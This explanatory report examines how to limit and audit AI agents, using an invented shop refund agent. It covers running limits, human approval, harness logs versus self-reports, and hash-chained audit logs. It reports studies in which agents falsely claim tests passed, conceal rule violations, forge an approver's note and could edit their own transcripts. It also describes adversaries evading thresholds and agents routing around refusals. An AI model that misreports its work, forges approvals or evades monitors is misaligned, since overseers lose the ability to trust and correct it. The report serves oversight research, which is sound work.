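Lowering the limit would make each refund smaller but would also block the refund for the $34 mug. Fernandez argues that no threshold can solve the problem, because the harm comes from the sequence of requests and the check examines only the current one. Rules about sequences belong to a class that the computer scientist Fred Schneider formalised as properties of a program's whole history of actions.

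Fernandez compared the two kinds of check on 500 financial requests, each acceptable on its own. A check without memory approved all 500. His system, which used the same scoring but also counted recent activity, let two go ahead without review. It began referring requests for review after three actions and refused them after eleven. The test shows the difference between the two checks, but it gives little evidence of how such a system would treat a shop that had 500 genuine refunds to make after a bad delivery.

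The simplest check with memory is a running total. The shop could use this rule:

```
allow(refund)  ⇔  amount ≤ $50
                  and (refunds in the last 24 hours) + amount ≤ $800
```

On a day with no other refunds, the rule would allow sixteen refunds of $49, a total of $784, and stop the seventeenth. If the shop had already made its usual 20 refunds of $34, a total of $680, only two more refunds of $49 would fit. A damaged shipment could use up the allowance by noon, so requests that would exceed it should probably go to a member of staff instead of being refused.

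The total must be stored where the agent can't reset it, and the payment service is a good place because all refunds pass through it. The service must also check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two refunds that arrive together could both be checked before either is added to the total, and both would pass even if the limit allowed only one more.

How well a limit on total activity works depends on which actions are counted together. An earlier version of Fernandez's system counted all of an agent's activity together, so frequent harmless operations in one area could cause it to refuse valuable work in another. The later version prevents these false refusals by keeping a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. This would work badly for the shop if each order were a separate resource, because forty refunds on forty orders would add one to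 each of forty counters instead of forty to one counter.

Counting each agent's actions separately leaves another gap. When Fernandez ran several agents against a shared resource, his system approved exactly two actions by each agent before it began to intervene, so total approvals grew in proportion to the number of agents. If the shop ran 20 copies of its refund agent under such a rule, they could issue 40 refunds, and the loss would again be $1,960. To limit its total losses, the shop has to count refunds by all its agents together.

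Kodathala's gateway limits how often an agent may use each tool, counting calls across a whole workspace. It doesn't count dollars, and its call count resets at fixed times. With a limit of ten refunds an hour, an agent could issue ten just before the hour and ten just after it. Kodathala acknowledges that harmful sequences of permitted calls remain possible.

Keeping a history can slow a large system. Fernandez's check takes less than a microsecond to decide, and it handled 920,000 requests a second with its history in fast memory. When he added a five-millisecond delay to the storage, the rate fell to 470 a second, which is still far more than a shop that makes 20 refunds a day would need.

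Someone who knows the thresholds can stay below them. Fernandez showed that an adversary with full knowledge of his formula could avoid triggering the controls. He therefore added a monitor that tracks how often requests trigger the controls, and it detected a drop in that rate three batches of requests before it reached zero. The rate also falls when agents behave better, so a drop does not always indicate an attack. At the shop, an attacker who took $784 a day would never exceed the daily limit. An additional limit per customer or per month would catch some of these slower thefts.

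### Asking a person to approve

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to allow it. A person can notice things that a rule misses, such as a complaint that doesn't match the attached photograph. But the protection depends on how carefully the person reads each request.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

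About three-quarters of respondents checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the survey underestimates the share who had become less careful.

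Developers' usage data fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges. A better test is whether people stop the dangerous ones. According to Hyrax's account of Anthropic's data, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

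Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated classifier. The classifier did much better than the testers, blocking 89% of the same commands, but it still let 116 dangerous commands through.

Despite this evidence, people may review well when they receive fewer, better-described requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but leave only 3% of individual prompts unapproved. This difference may reflect more careful review, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

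Salerno and colleagues recommend that an approval request state what could go wrong and whether the user can undo it. A refund prompt could say that this would be the customer's fourth refund this month and that the shop could not recover the money, instead of showing only `issue_refund(1042, 34)`. The harness should take those facts from the order and payment records, because a tricked model could write a reassuring description of a bad refund. The shop could also reserve such prompts for refunds above $50 or the daily total, so that Maya might see two a day instead of 20.

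Setting rules in advance does not reliably replace these decisions. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", then explicitly approved most of the overreach when asked.

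Some products reduce prompts by letting one approval cover later actions. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an option to approve an action once or to approve that type of action for the whole session. If Maya chose the second option after seeing one $49 refund, the other 39 refunds would go through without a prompt. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

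Other products give the decision to a second model. Codex can send requests that would cross its sandbox boundary to a reviewer agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for a person about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. This approval rate is as hard to interpret as the rate for human reviewers.

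Li and colleagues simulated five kinds of failure, such as a dropped connection, in the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI, and both reviewers blocked the action every time. However, both read text that the agent controls, so injected instructions might influence them too. Li and colleagues did not test whether such text could lead a reviewer to approve a harmful action.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by pursuing the same task another way. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had meant to set. When OpenAI's reviewer denies a request, it tells the agent to find a materially safer path or ask the user, and OpenAI automatically stops a run after repeated denials.

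In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that an approval step is effective only if a rejection reaches a component that can block the action. If Maya rejects a refund on order 1042, the harness should tell the model and also have the payment service refuse refunds on that order until she changes her mind, whichever tool the agent tries.

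## What do an agent's own logs and reports record, and how accurate are they?

Permission checks limit what an agent can do, but the shop needs records to find out what it did. A typical agent leaves two. Ordinary code in the harness writes the *harness log*, a list of tool calls, as it carries them out. The language model writes the *self-report*, its own account of what it did, usually in its final message. People call both of these the agent's log.

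Suppose Maya asks the refund agent to deal with ticket 8841, from the customer with the broken mug. The agent makes three tool calls, which read the ticket, fetch order 1042 and refund $34. It then writes to Maya:

> I confirmed that the mug in order 1042 arrived broken and refunded $34.

The harness log has an entry for the refund but none for confirming the damage, because the agent only read the customer's description. Maya can't tell from the message that the payment was completed but the damage is only the customer's unverified claim.

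### What a useful log entry contains

A log entry for the refund could contain these fields:

| Field | Value for the mug refund | What it lets the shop establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12:01:14 UTC, 7 October 2026 | The order of events |
| Agent | `refund-agent` | Whether an agent or a person acted |
| User | `maya` | Who asked for the work |
| Grant | `g-8841` | Which of Maya's requests the action served |
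| Tool | `issue_refund` | What kind of action it was |
| Arguments | Order 1042, $34.00 | Which order, and how much |
| Decision | Allowed under the $50 limit | Which rule let the action through |
| Result | Succeeded | Whether money moved or the agent only tried |
| Shared identifier | Refund `r-2093` | Which row to check in the payment service's records |

Mishra and Sharad require the first five fields in their own format, along with a general label for the action and an identifier for the entry. The grant is the delegation identifier they propose for telling one user's tasks apart. They simulated matching actions to tasks without it, using only the identifiers that ordinary tracing tools attach to linked operations. These identifiers recovered a median of 6% of a task's actions when the task ran in parallel across several tools, and 4% when the agent kept retrying steps. In another workload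 the identifiers recovered every action, but only because each task there happened to form a single trace.

The extra fields added little overhead in a small test deployment, increasing each entry from 341 to 588 bytes and adding less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of tool calls. Mishra and Sharad also want the log to mark a missing grant as unknown instead of leaving the field out, so that an investigator can tell a gap in the records from an action that nobody delegated.

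Their format omits the contents of tool calls. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, counts a log as recording inputs and results only if it includes their content, not just a time and a status. The shop needs at least some of that content, because without the amount a $34 refund looks the same as a $340 one. But an order record also contains the customer's address, and a log that copies every result becomes a second customer database. Surapani and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive fields, so the shop could log the order number and amount but not the address.

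The result should come from the payment service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging system, specifies that this field records the observable outcome, not the agent's interpretation. Its entries also record who approved an action, when, and what the approval prompt showed them. If Maya approved a $60 refund, the shop could later check whether the prompt showed her that it was the customer's fourth refund that month. The sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) also includes the number of times the agent has changed its plan since the user approved it.

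Even in a harness log, some values may come from the model, such as the reason for a refund. Mishra and Sharad therefore treat labels the agent supplies as untrusted hints and separate them from values the recording system establishes itself, such as the time and the authenticated user.

### How much of the work appears in a self-report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the two records in real use. It analyses SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The collection includes 355,942 tool calls, and Claude Code accounts for about 83% of the sessions.

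They treated the agent's final message in each session as its self-report, and used a language model to split it into separate claims. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the harness log. A claim that named a file or command went to the first action that involved it. A language model placed the claims that this rule couldn't. *Omission* is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

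```
omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)
```

For ticket 8841, if only the claim about the refund matches an action, the report omits two of the three actions, so the omission rate is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Maya would hardly mind that the two lookups were left out.

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both records, the self-reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agents' actions.

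The reports' brevity explains much of this. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%. Even "I updated all 15 files" would count as referring to one action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log.

They also tested how much of the log a language model could work out from the report alone. The model listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They compared this list with the log using F1, a score that combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of logged actions that were listed. The average was 0.202 out of a possible 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

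A report's length also limits this score. If the reader lists four actions from a session of 59 and all four are right, the score is 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. The median score in the study was about the same, at 0.14, so the low scores show that self-reports are short, but not that they are wrong.

Short reports are still a problem for oversight. If the refund agent clears 20 tickets and also exports the customer list, a four-sentence summary can leave out the export as easily as a routine lookup. About 0.3% of the actions in the study matched patterns for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A supervisor would most want to know about these actions, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give no separate omission rate for them.

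An unusually thin report is also a weak sign that a developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened.

The study also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. The correlation was 0.55 across 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report. For example, a refund agent that planned to check a photograph but skipped that step might still describe its work in the planned order.

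Part of this pattern follows from how the study measured it. When an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. A report can therefore score as closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent departed from the plan, which makes the correlation weaker evidence of drift than it appears.

### Why the study gives no rate of false claims

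To count false statements in agents' reports, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked whether the log supported each claim. Simple rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged nearly all the others. By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support in the log.

They then coded 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The hand coding matched the model's verdicts on 56% of these claims, and Cohen's kappa was 0.185, far below any usual standard. The model rated 67% of the claims as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding.

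For this reason, the researchers draw no conclusion from the 35.3%. The model's errors mostly favoured the agent, so the true share is probably higher. But the hand-coded figure can't replace the 35.3%, because the researchers picked the 99 claims only from those the model had judged, and did so to cover each kind of verdict.

One agent reported, "All tests pass," but it had never run the tests, and its log contained only file reads and text searches. Another reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code, when it had only inspected an automated build and read some files. About a third of all the claims concerned outcomes like these. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software should link each such claim to the action that verified it, and mark any claim that has no such action. Maya's screen could then show that nothing in the log supports "confirmed that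 the mug arrived broken".

Other counts show that false reports are a common complaint. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described, and 10.3% of them involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files it claimed to have finished. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes where agent and developer were in conflict. Both percentages are shares of known problems, so they don't measure how often agents misreport in ordinary work.

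An agent usually has the information it needs to avoid such errors, because the results of its tool calls are already in the text the model reads. Telling it to look at them may not be enough. In an experiment for *The Agent Knew* (2026), researchers asked agents that had taken unauthorised actions to write a final report. The agents told more lies when the request also instructed them to check the report against the actions they had executed than when the request was neutral.

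An agent's report may also include claims from other agents. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 can repeat sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them. If the payment sub-agent wrongly reports a refund as complete, the refund agent may tell Maya the same, and both reports would rest on the sub-agent's claim.

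### What agents report after breaking a rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' reports when accuracy matters more, just after the agent has done something it was not allowed to do. It uses 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations, including a retailer, a payments company and a university. In each, a user gives the agent an ordinary task and leaves. The agent can complete the task only by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a payment that still lacks a second signature. The agent should instead do the permitted part, stop and report back.

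The researchers varied whether the rule appeared in an internal document or in the user's own instructions, and how hard the harness pressed the agent to finish. Under the *persistence* condition, the harness instructed the agent not to stop until the task was done, and automatically prompted it to continue up to six times if it stopped early. These prompts were marked as not coming from the user.

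The study covered 13,968 runs of 12 models with openly available weights. Code checked the tools' audit logs and the final state of the data to determine whether the agent had broken the rule. It did not use the agent's reasoning or its report.

| Where the rule appeared | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

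When the rule was in a document and the harness pushed the agent to finish, 98.3% of the violations came after a tool had shown the agent the rule, so ignorance of the rule explains very few of them.

Lee and colleagues sampled 178 violations and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, classify what the agent said afterwards. The table gives the results for seven of the 12 models and the total for all 12.

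| Model | Violations judged | Falsely reported compliance | Described the action but not as a violation | Disclosed the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 20 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
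| All 12 models | 178 | 60 | 49 | 67 |

The last column includes reports that disclosed the violation but tried to justify it. Two reports, one by Muse Glimmer 30B and one by gpt-oss-120b, did not mention the violation.

Some of the false reports were specific. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, and the system notified 6,412 email subscribers. The agent's final report listed the update as "still a draft awaiting Adaeze's sign-off." Anyone relying on that report would have had no reason to check whether the update had gone out.

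Muse Glimmer 30B went further and altered a work record. A regulatory return needed the finance chief's signature, so the agent added a note that he had approved it by email. It then submitted the return with an override option and presented the approval as fact in its final report. The tool accepted the note. A log of the tool call would show that the agent wrote it, but someone who read only the return would see an approval. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends that approvals in live systems include a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. A note typed by an agent would lack this.

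The differences between models are large, but the zeros in the table are weak evidence. A model that falsely reported compliance in a quarter of its violations would still have about a 6% chance of making no false reports in ten violations. The evidence is even weaker for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had five judged runs, and GLM 5.3, which had one. These models contributed few cases because they rarely broke rules, and their low rate of violations is a better reason to trust them than the accuracy of their reports.

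The figure of 60 false reports in 178 is not a general rate either, because the sample included only tasks on which a model broke the rule with persistence and obeyed the rule without it, and at most ten such pairs for each model and each position of the rule. Lee and colleagues also used a single harness, no proprietary models, and scenarios that a model could not finish honestly.

The classification depends on a model's judgement. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 21 runs a second time, it put 86% of the reports in the same category as before. Its judgements were therefore fairly consistent, but a person might still disagree with them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's adjudicator had failed when tested for agreement with human judgement.

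This uncertainty doesn't apply to the violations themselves, since code found them in the logs and data. But the researchers knew in advance which item each rule protected. The shop's log would show a refund on order 1042 whether or not Maya had reserved spring-sale orders for herself, so someone would have to compare the entry with her instruction to see a violation.

### When the agent can edit its own log

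*Unfinished-Bench* kept its audit logs on a separate server from the agent's shell. Coding agents commonly store their transcripts as files on the same machine where they run commands, so the model can use a file tool or a shell to change entries even if the harness wrote them correctly.

In experiments by Li and colleagues, two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, could rewrite their own transcripts with approval prompts switched off. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because an unrelated filter rejected the form of the command, and nothing protected the file itself. These tests show that the agents' tools allow such changes, but not that agents make them without being told to.

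A changed transcript can also affect what the agent does next, because the harness loads the transcript back into the model's input when a user resumes an earlier session. Li and colleagues added a forged record in the transcript's own format, and all three agents loaded it as a message from the user in all eight runs. Someone who can edit the refund agent's saved session could therefore insert an instruction that would look like Maya's to both the agent and anyone who later read the transcript.

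The risk that an agent will alter its own log depends on its tools. A shop's refund agent with three narrow tools can't open its log, so an investigator can rely on the entries as long as the harness and the machine are secure. If the shop adds a command shell, only the file's permissions protect the log. The shop can move the log to a system that the agent can't change, or compare it with the payment service's own records.

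Even an unaltered harness log may show a script that issues forty refunds as a single entry, while the payment service has forty rows.

### The case for asking agents for their reasons

If the shop responded to this evidence by ignoring self-reports and using only the harness log, it would have no record of why the agent took an action. Two runs of the refund agent could make identical tool calls to refund $34 on order 1042, one because the customer described a broken mug and the other because she threatened to post a bad review.

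Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, argue that agents should record their reasons in a fixed format as they work. Their main example is an agent at a cloud company that investigates a database failure. The agent checks whether a component called a listener is running. It might do this because it is working through every layer of the system, or because it recognised a code in the error message. An analyst might find the reason in the model's text, but the model may not have stated it, and the wording would vary from run to run.

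For each step, their format has fields for the agent's intent, its observation and its inference, alongside the tool call. The refund agent's entry for its second step could look like this:

```
{
  "intent": "Check that order 1042 includes the mug and is within the limit",
  "tool_call": { "tool": "get_order", "order": "1042" },
  "observation": "One mug, $34, delivered on Tuesday",
  "inference": "The limit allows a refund. The customer reports damage. Refund $34."
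}
```

Because every entry has the same fields, an operator can search thousands of them. Vispute and Kadam want to find out, for example, how often human experts reject a diagnosis when the agent gave its confidence as below 0.7. The shop could check how often its agent refunded an order based only on a customer's description. A harness log that records only the order and amount wouldn't show this.

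They estimate that these records would take 25 to 130 kilobytes for a ten-step investigation, compared with about 560 kilobytes for saving the agent's full state at every step. They calculated these figures for an invented case rather than measuring them, and a plain harness log could be smaller than either. The agent also has to write the additional text, which makes the model more expensive to run.

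Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may invent a justification after the fact or fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases. They point out that doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported, yet both professions rely on them for review. The comparison is limited because a doctor can be questioned and held responsible for a false note. Their better argument is that other records can expose some of the errors in an agent's account.

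In one design, three separate programs record what the agent does. One copies its requests to outside tools, another logs its shell commands, and a third watches for changes to files. The agent can read these logs but not alter them. After each session, a script compares them with the agent's own account to find calls that the agent invented, left out or described wrongly. In one case, an agent reported searching in the Montreal region when its request had specified Ashburn. The script scores each investigation from 0 to 1 for how well the records agree.

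The script can also compare an agent's stated intentions with its actions. If an agent says it will rule out a network fault, the logs should contain a network check. For the mug, code could check the item, price and delivery date in the observation against the order database.

None of these checks can show that the stated reason produced the decision, and the same doubt applies to reasoning traces. The design is also largely untested. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, base it on early experience with one agent and describe a full evaluation only as a plan.

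The shop can still use both records. Code can generate the list of refunds in Maya's summary, with amounts and refund numbers, directly from the harness log, so the model can't misstate them. The model can add its reason for each refund and anything that doesn't fit in a tool call, such as the customer's remark that a shard cut her son's hand.

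## How can a log convince someone who does not trust the agent?

Maya can rely on the harness log if she trusts the harness and the people who run it, but an outsider may trust neither. For example, the shop's auditor might want evidence that the agent paid only the refunds that staff had approved. The shop would itself be an outsider if it hired another company to run the agent. Cryptography can show an outsider whether anyone has changed the log since the harness wrote it, but the outsider needs a record that someone else wrote to check whether the harness logged everything.

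### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two pieces of data that share one. A *hash chain* uses this to tie each log entry to all the entries before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), i, entry_i)
```

H is the hash function, i is the entry's position in the log, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. The harness stores each hash beside its entry.

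Suppose the agent refunded $340 for the $34 mug, and someone later edits the second entry to hide the mistake. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| i | Original entry | Stored hash | Entry after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 1042 | 7c1e | Read order 1042 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund $340 on order 1042 | a94b | Refund $34 on order 1042 | 03d8 |
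| 3 | Close ticket 8841 | 51f0 | Close ticket 8841 | e6b2 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 03d8 for the second entry but finds a94b stored beside it. If the forger replaces a94b with 03d8, the third entry's stored hash no longer matches the recomputed one, because it depends on the second entry's hash.

But the forger can replace the third hash too. The hash function is public and needs no key, so anyone who can write to the whole file can recompute every hash after the edit, and the altered log will pass the check. The auditor therefore needs a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash stored where the forger can't change it. This one hash protects every entry before it. If the auditor received 51f0 on the day of the refund, a chain that now ends in e6b2 must have changed.

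*Agent Flight Recorder* tested these layers by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. A plain chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. The chain also missed a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is consistent on its own, so the difference was revealed only by comparing them with an outside checkpoint.

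Signing the entries stops a forger who lacks the signing key, but the suspect often has the key. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite their product's records and sign them again. Only someone who held an earlier export could prove that the records had changed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports the same weakness in *NovaFabric*, a system that seals records of agents' runs, where whoever controls the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect.

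The shop could send its checkpoints to the auditor, to a timestamping service or to a public blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* uses a blockchain and estimates a cost of $2.30 for 100,000 entries, with one checkpoint per 100 entries on a low-fee network. It argues that this is worthwhile when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone to trust. A shop that has already chosen an auditor can use something simpler. In either case, the operator can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last checkpoint. At one action a second and one checkpoint per 100 entries, that is up to 100 seconds of activity. Recording an entry locally takes little time or storage, with a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for the full system, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging.

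### Short proofs for long logs

To check one refund against a checkpoint, an auditor with a hash chain has to recompute every entry from that refund to the checkpoint. A *Merkle tree* makes this much shorter by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the *root*. For four entries:

```
a = H(entry_1)    b = H(entry_2)    c = H(entry_3)    d = H(entry_4)
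root = H( H(a, b), H(c, d) )
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the entry itself, the hash d and the combined hash H(a, b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d, and combines the result with H(a, b). They then compare the final hash with the root they received earlier. The auditor does not need to read the other three entries, which may concern other customers.

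Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof has 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured this same size in a system that records agents' actions on personal computers. Zhang also cites Crosby and Wallach's calculation that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of about 3 kilobytes. A similar proof can show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's, unchanged, so an auditor who keeps old roots can confirm that the shop has only added entries.

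A Merkle tree needs an outside checkpoint just as a chain does. Zhang notes that anyone with full administrative control of the computer could stop the recording program, change the stored entries and rebuild the tree.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has *integrity* if nobody has altered its entries. It is *complete* if it contains every relevant action. Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees are ways to check integrity. NovaFabric's own tests show that a log can have integrity and still be incomplete. The system recorded every model call and tool call that the tests expected, and it rejected all three kinds of tampering that Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried, but it captured only about 65% of the types of evidence that the test scenarios specified.

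Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no amount of protection for the entries can make up for a missing one. Applied to the shop, their argument goes as follows:

1. The agent and the team that runs it write and sign the harness log, and they are able to leave an action out.
2. An auditor has a rule for judging the claim "every refund was approved" from that log alone. The rule is sound, which means that it returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.
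3. On some day every refund was approved, so the claim is true.
4. Now imagine the same day with one extra refund, which nobody approved and the harness did not log. The claim is false, but the log is identical, and so are its signatures, its hash chain and every checkpoint taken from it.
5. The rule reads the same data in both cases and must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong on the second day and "contradicted" would be wrong on the first, so the rule has to return "undecidable".

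The reasoning is hard to dispute once someone accepts the fourth step, which assumes that an unlogged refund was possible. A shop can change the outcome by requiring every refund to pass through a payment service that keeps its own ledger. The extra refund would then appear in that ledger, and an auditor who read both records could tell the two days apart.

A signed log can still be useful despite the proof, because disproving a claim takes much less evidence than proving it. One genuine refund without an approval contradicts "every refund was approved", even if half the other records are missing. The proof also does not show that agents often omit actions.

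### A test with 28 falsified logs

Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The experimenters gave aider, a coding agent's harness, a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false logs. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

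That result was certain in advance, since a chain computed over false entries is still valid. Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. One part of it copied everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another recorded each program the agent started and each file it changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness log and flagged all 28 runs. It counted anything found only in the ledger as an omission and anything found only in the log as a fabrication.

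The researchers knew what was false in those runs and call this the easiest of their tests. In a harder one, they fixed every comparison rule before collecting 84 new runs, then altered copies of the logs. The script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs until the researchers extended its list of exceptions. A team that adopts the method should therefore expect to spend time tuning it to its own harness.

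The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, yet the logs from those runs looked complete.

Careful reading was not a substitute for the second record. Dai and colleagues had three language models and a panel of people judge whether logs had been altered. The model that best distinguished altered logs from originals classified 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals as altered. The panel, by majority vote, classified 37% and 10% as altered.

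An outside ledger has weaknesses of its own. If a harness gives false information to both the model and the log, for example by reporting a failed test as passed, the ledger's copy of the conversation contains the same false information. Dai and colleagues set up this case. The other half of the ledger, which had recorded how the test program really ended, exposed the deception in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. They also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to write fabrications that would pass them. It succeeded only by repeating genuine sentences from the log, which worked in all 35 attempts until a one-line fix blocked it.

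The method relies on the ledger's operator being honest. To check this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched the ledger exactly. The tests covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for days.

Few agents keep a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Dai and colleagues used a language model to examine 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept such a record. A second model from another company also found none.

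### Three records of one day's refunds

Suppose the shop tells its auditor that a person approves every refund. Zhao and colleagues would call this uncheckable as it stands. They require a claim to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The shop could restate the claim like this:

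> On the given day, every refund the refund agent issued met version 3 of the refund policy. Before each payment, a signed-in staff member had approved a grant that named the order and the maximum amount.

The harness logs tool calls, the authorization server records each grant and who approved it, and the payment service keeps a ledger of money paid out. The table applies the claim to three days.

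| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log | 20 refunds | 20 refunds; for order 1077, a note that Maya clicked "Approve" in the chat window | 20 refunds |
| Authorization server | 20 matching grants | 19 matching grants, none for order 1077 | 20 matching grants |
| Payments ledger | The same 20 refunds, all by the agent | The same 20 refunds, all by the agent | The same 20, and one more made with a static key that several programs share |
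| Verdict | Supported | Contradicted | Undecidable |

Monday's verdict depends more on the payments ledger than on the harness log. The ledger shows there was no twenty-first refund, provided the agent has no other way to pay a customer.

On Tuesday, the harness recorded a click under Maya's account, but the authorization server has no grant for order 1077. The click might be genuine or recorded by mistake, and either way it doesn't show which amount Maya approved. The policy requires a grant, so this one exception contradicts the claim for the whole day. This conclusion holds only if the server's log is complete. If the server had lost an hour of its log during a move to new storage, the grant might have existed, and the auditor would have to return "undecidable" and report the lost log as a separate failing.

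Wednesday's harness log has a valid hash chain, but the ledger contains a refund that is missing from the log. The agent may have issued it through a shell command, or the shop's bookkeeping program may have used the same key. The claim covers only the agent's refunds, so the auditor cannot tell whether it is true without knowing who used the key. Giving each program its own credential would prevent the same gap from recurring.

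Maya could approve several refunds at once with a single grant that lists the orders. Zhao and colleagues prefer such batches because constant approvals may lead people to approve by habit. However, a grant does not show what Maya understood when she approved it.

The shop example is modeled on a case Zhao and colleagues constructed, in which an agent emails documents. They did not run an agent or test how often auditors using the method reach correct verdicts.

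### Receipts from the service that did the work

The shop can read the payments ledger because it is the payment service's customer. Often the person who wants to check an agent has no such access, or would have to ask dozens of services. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service should issue a signed receipt for every request it receives from an agent. In his protocol, called Sello, a refund would produce a receipt as follows:

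1. The agent's token contains the owner's public encryption key. The token's signature covers the key, so the agent can't substitute another.
2. The payment service handles the refund and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the service's own key, and publishes it in a public Merkle log.
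4. The owner searches the log for receipts linked to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Figuera compared seven similar systems and found that none had the receiving service sign receipts this way. In most of them, the signing key belongs to the agent, its operator or a gateway the operator controls.

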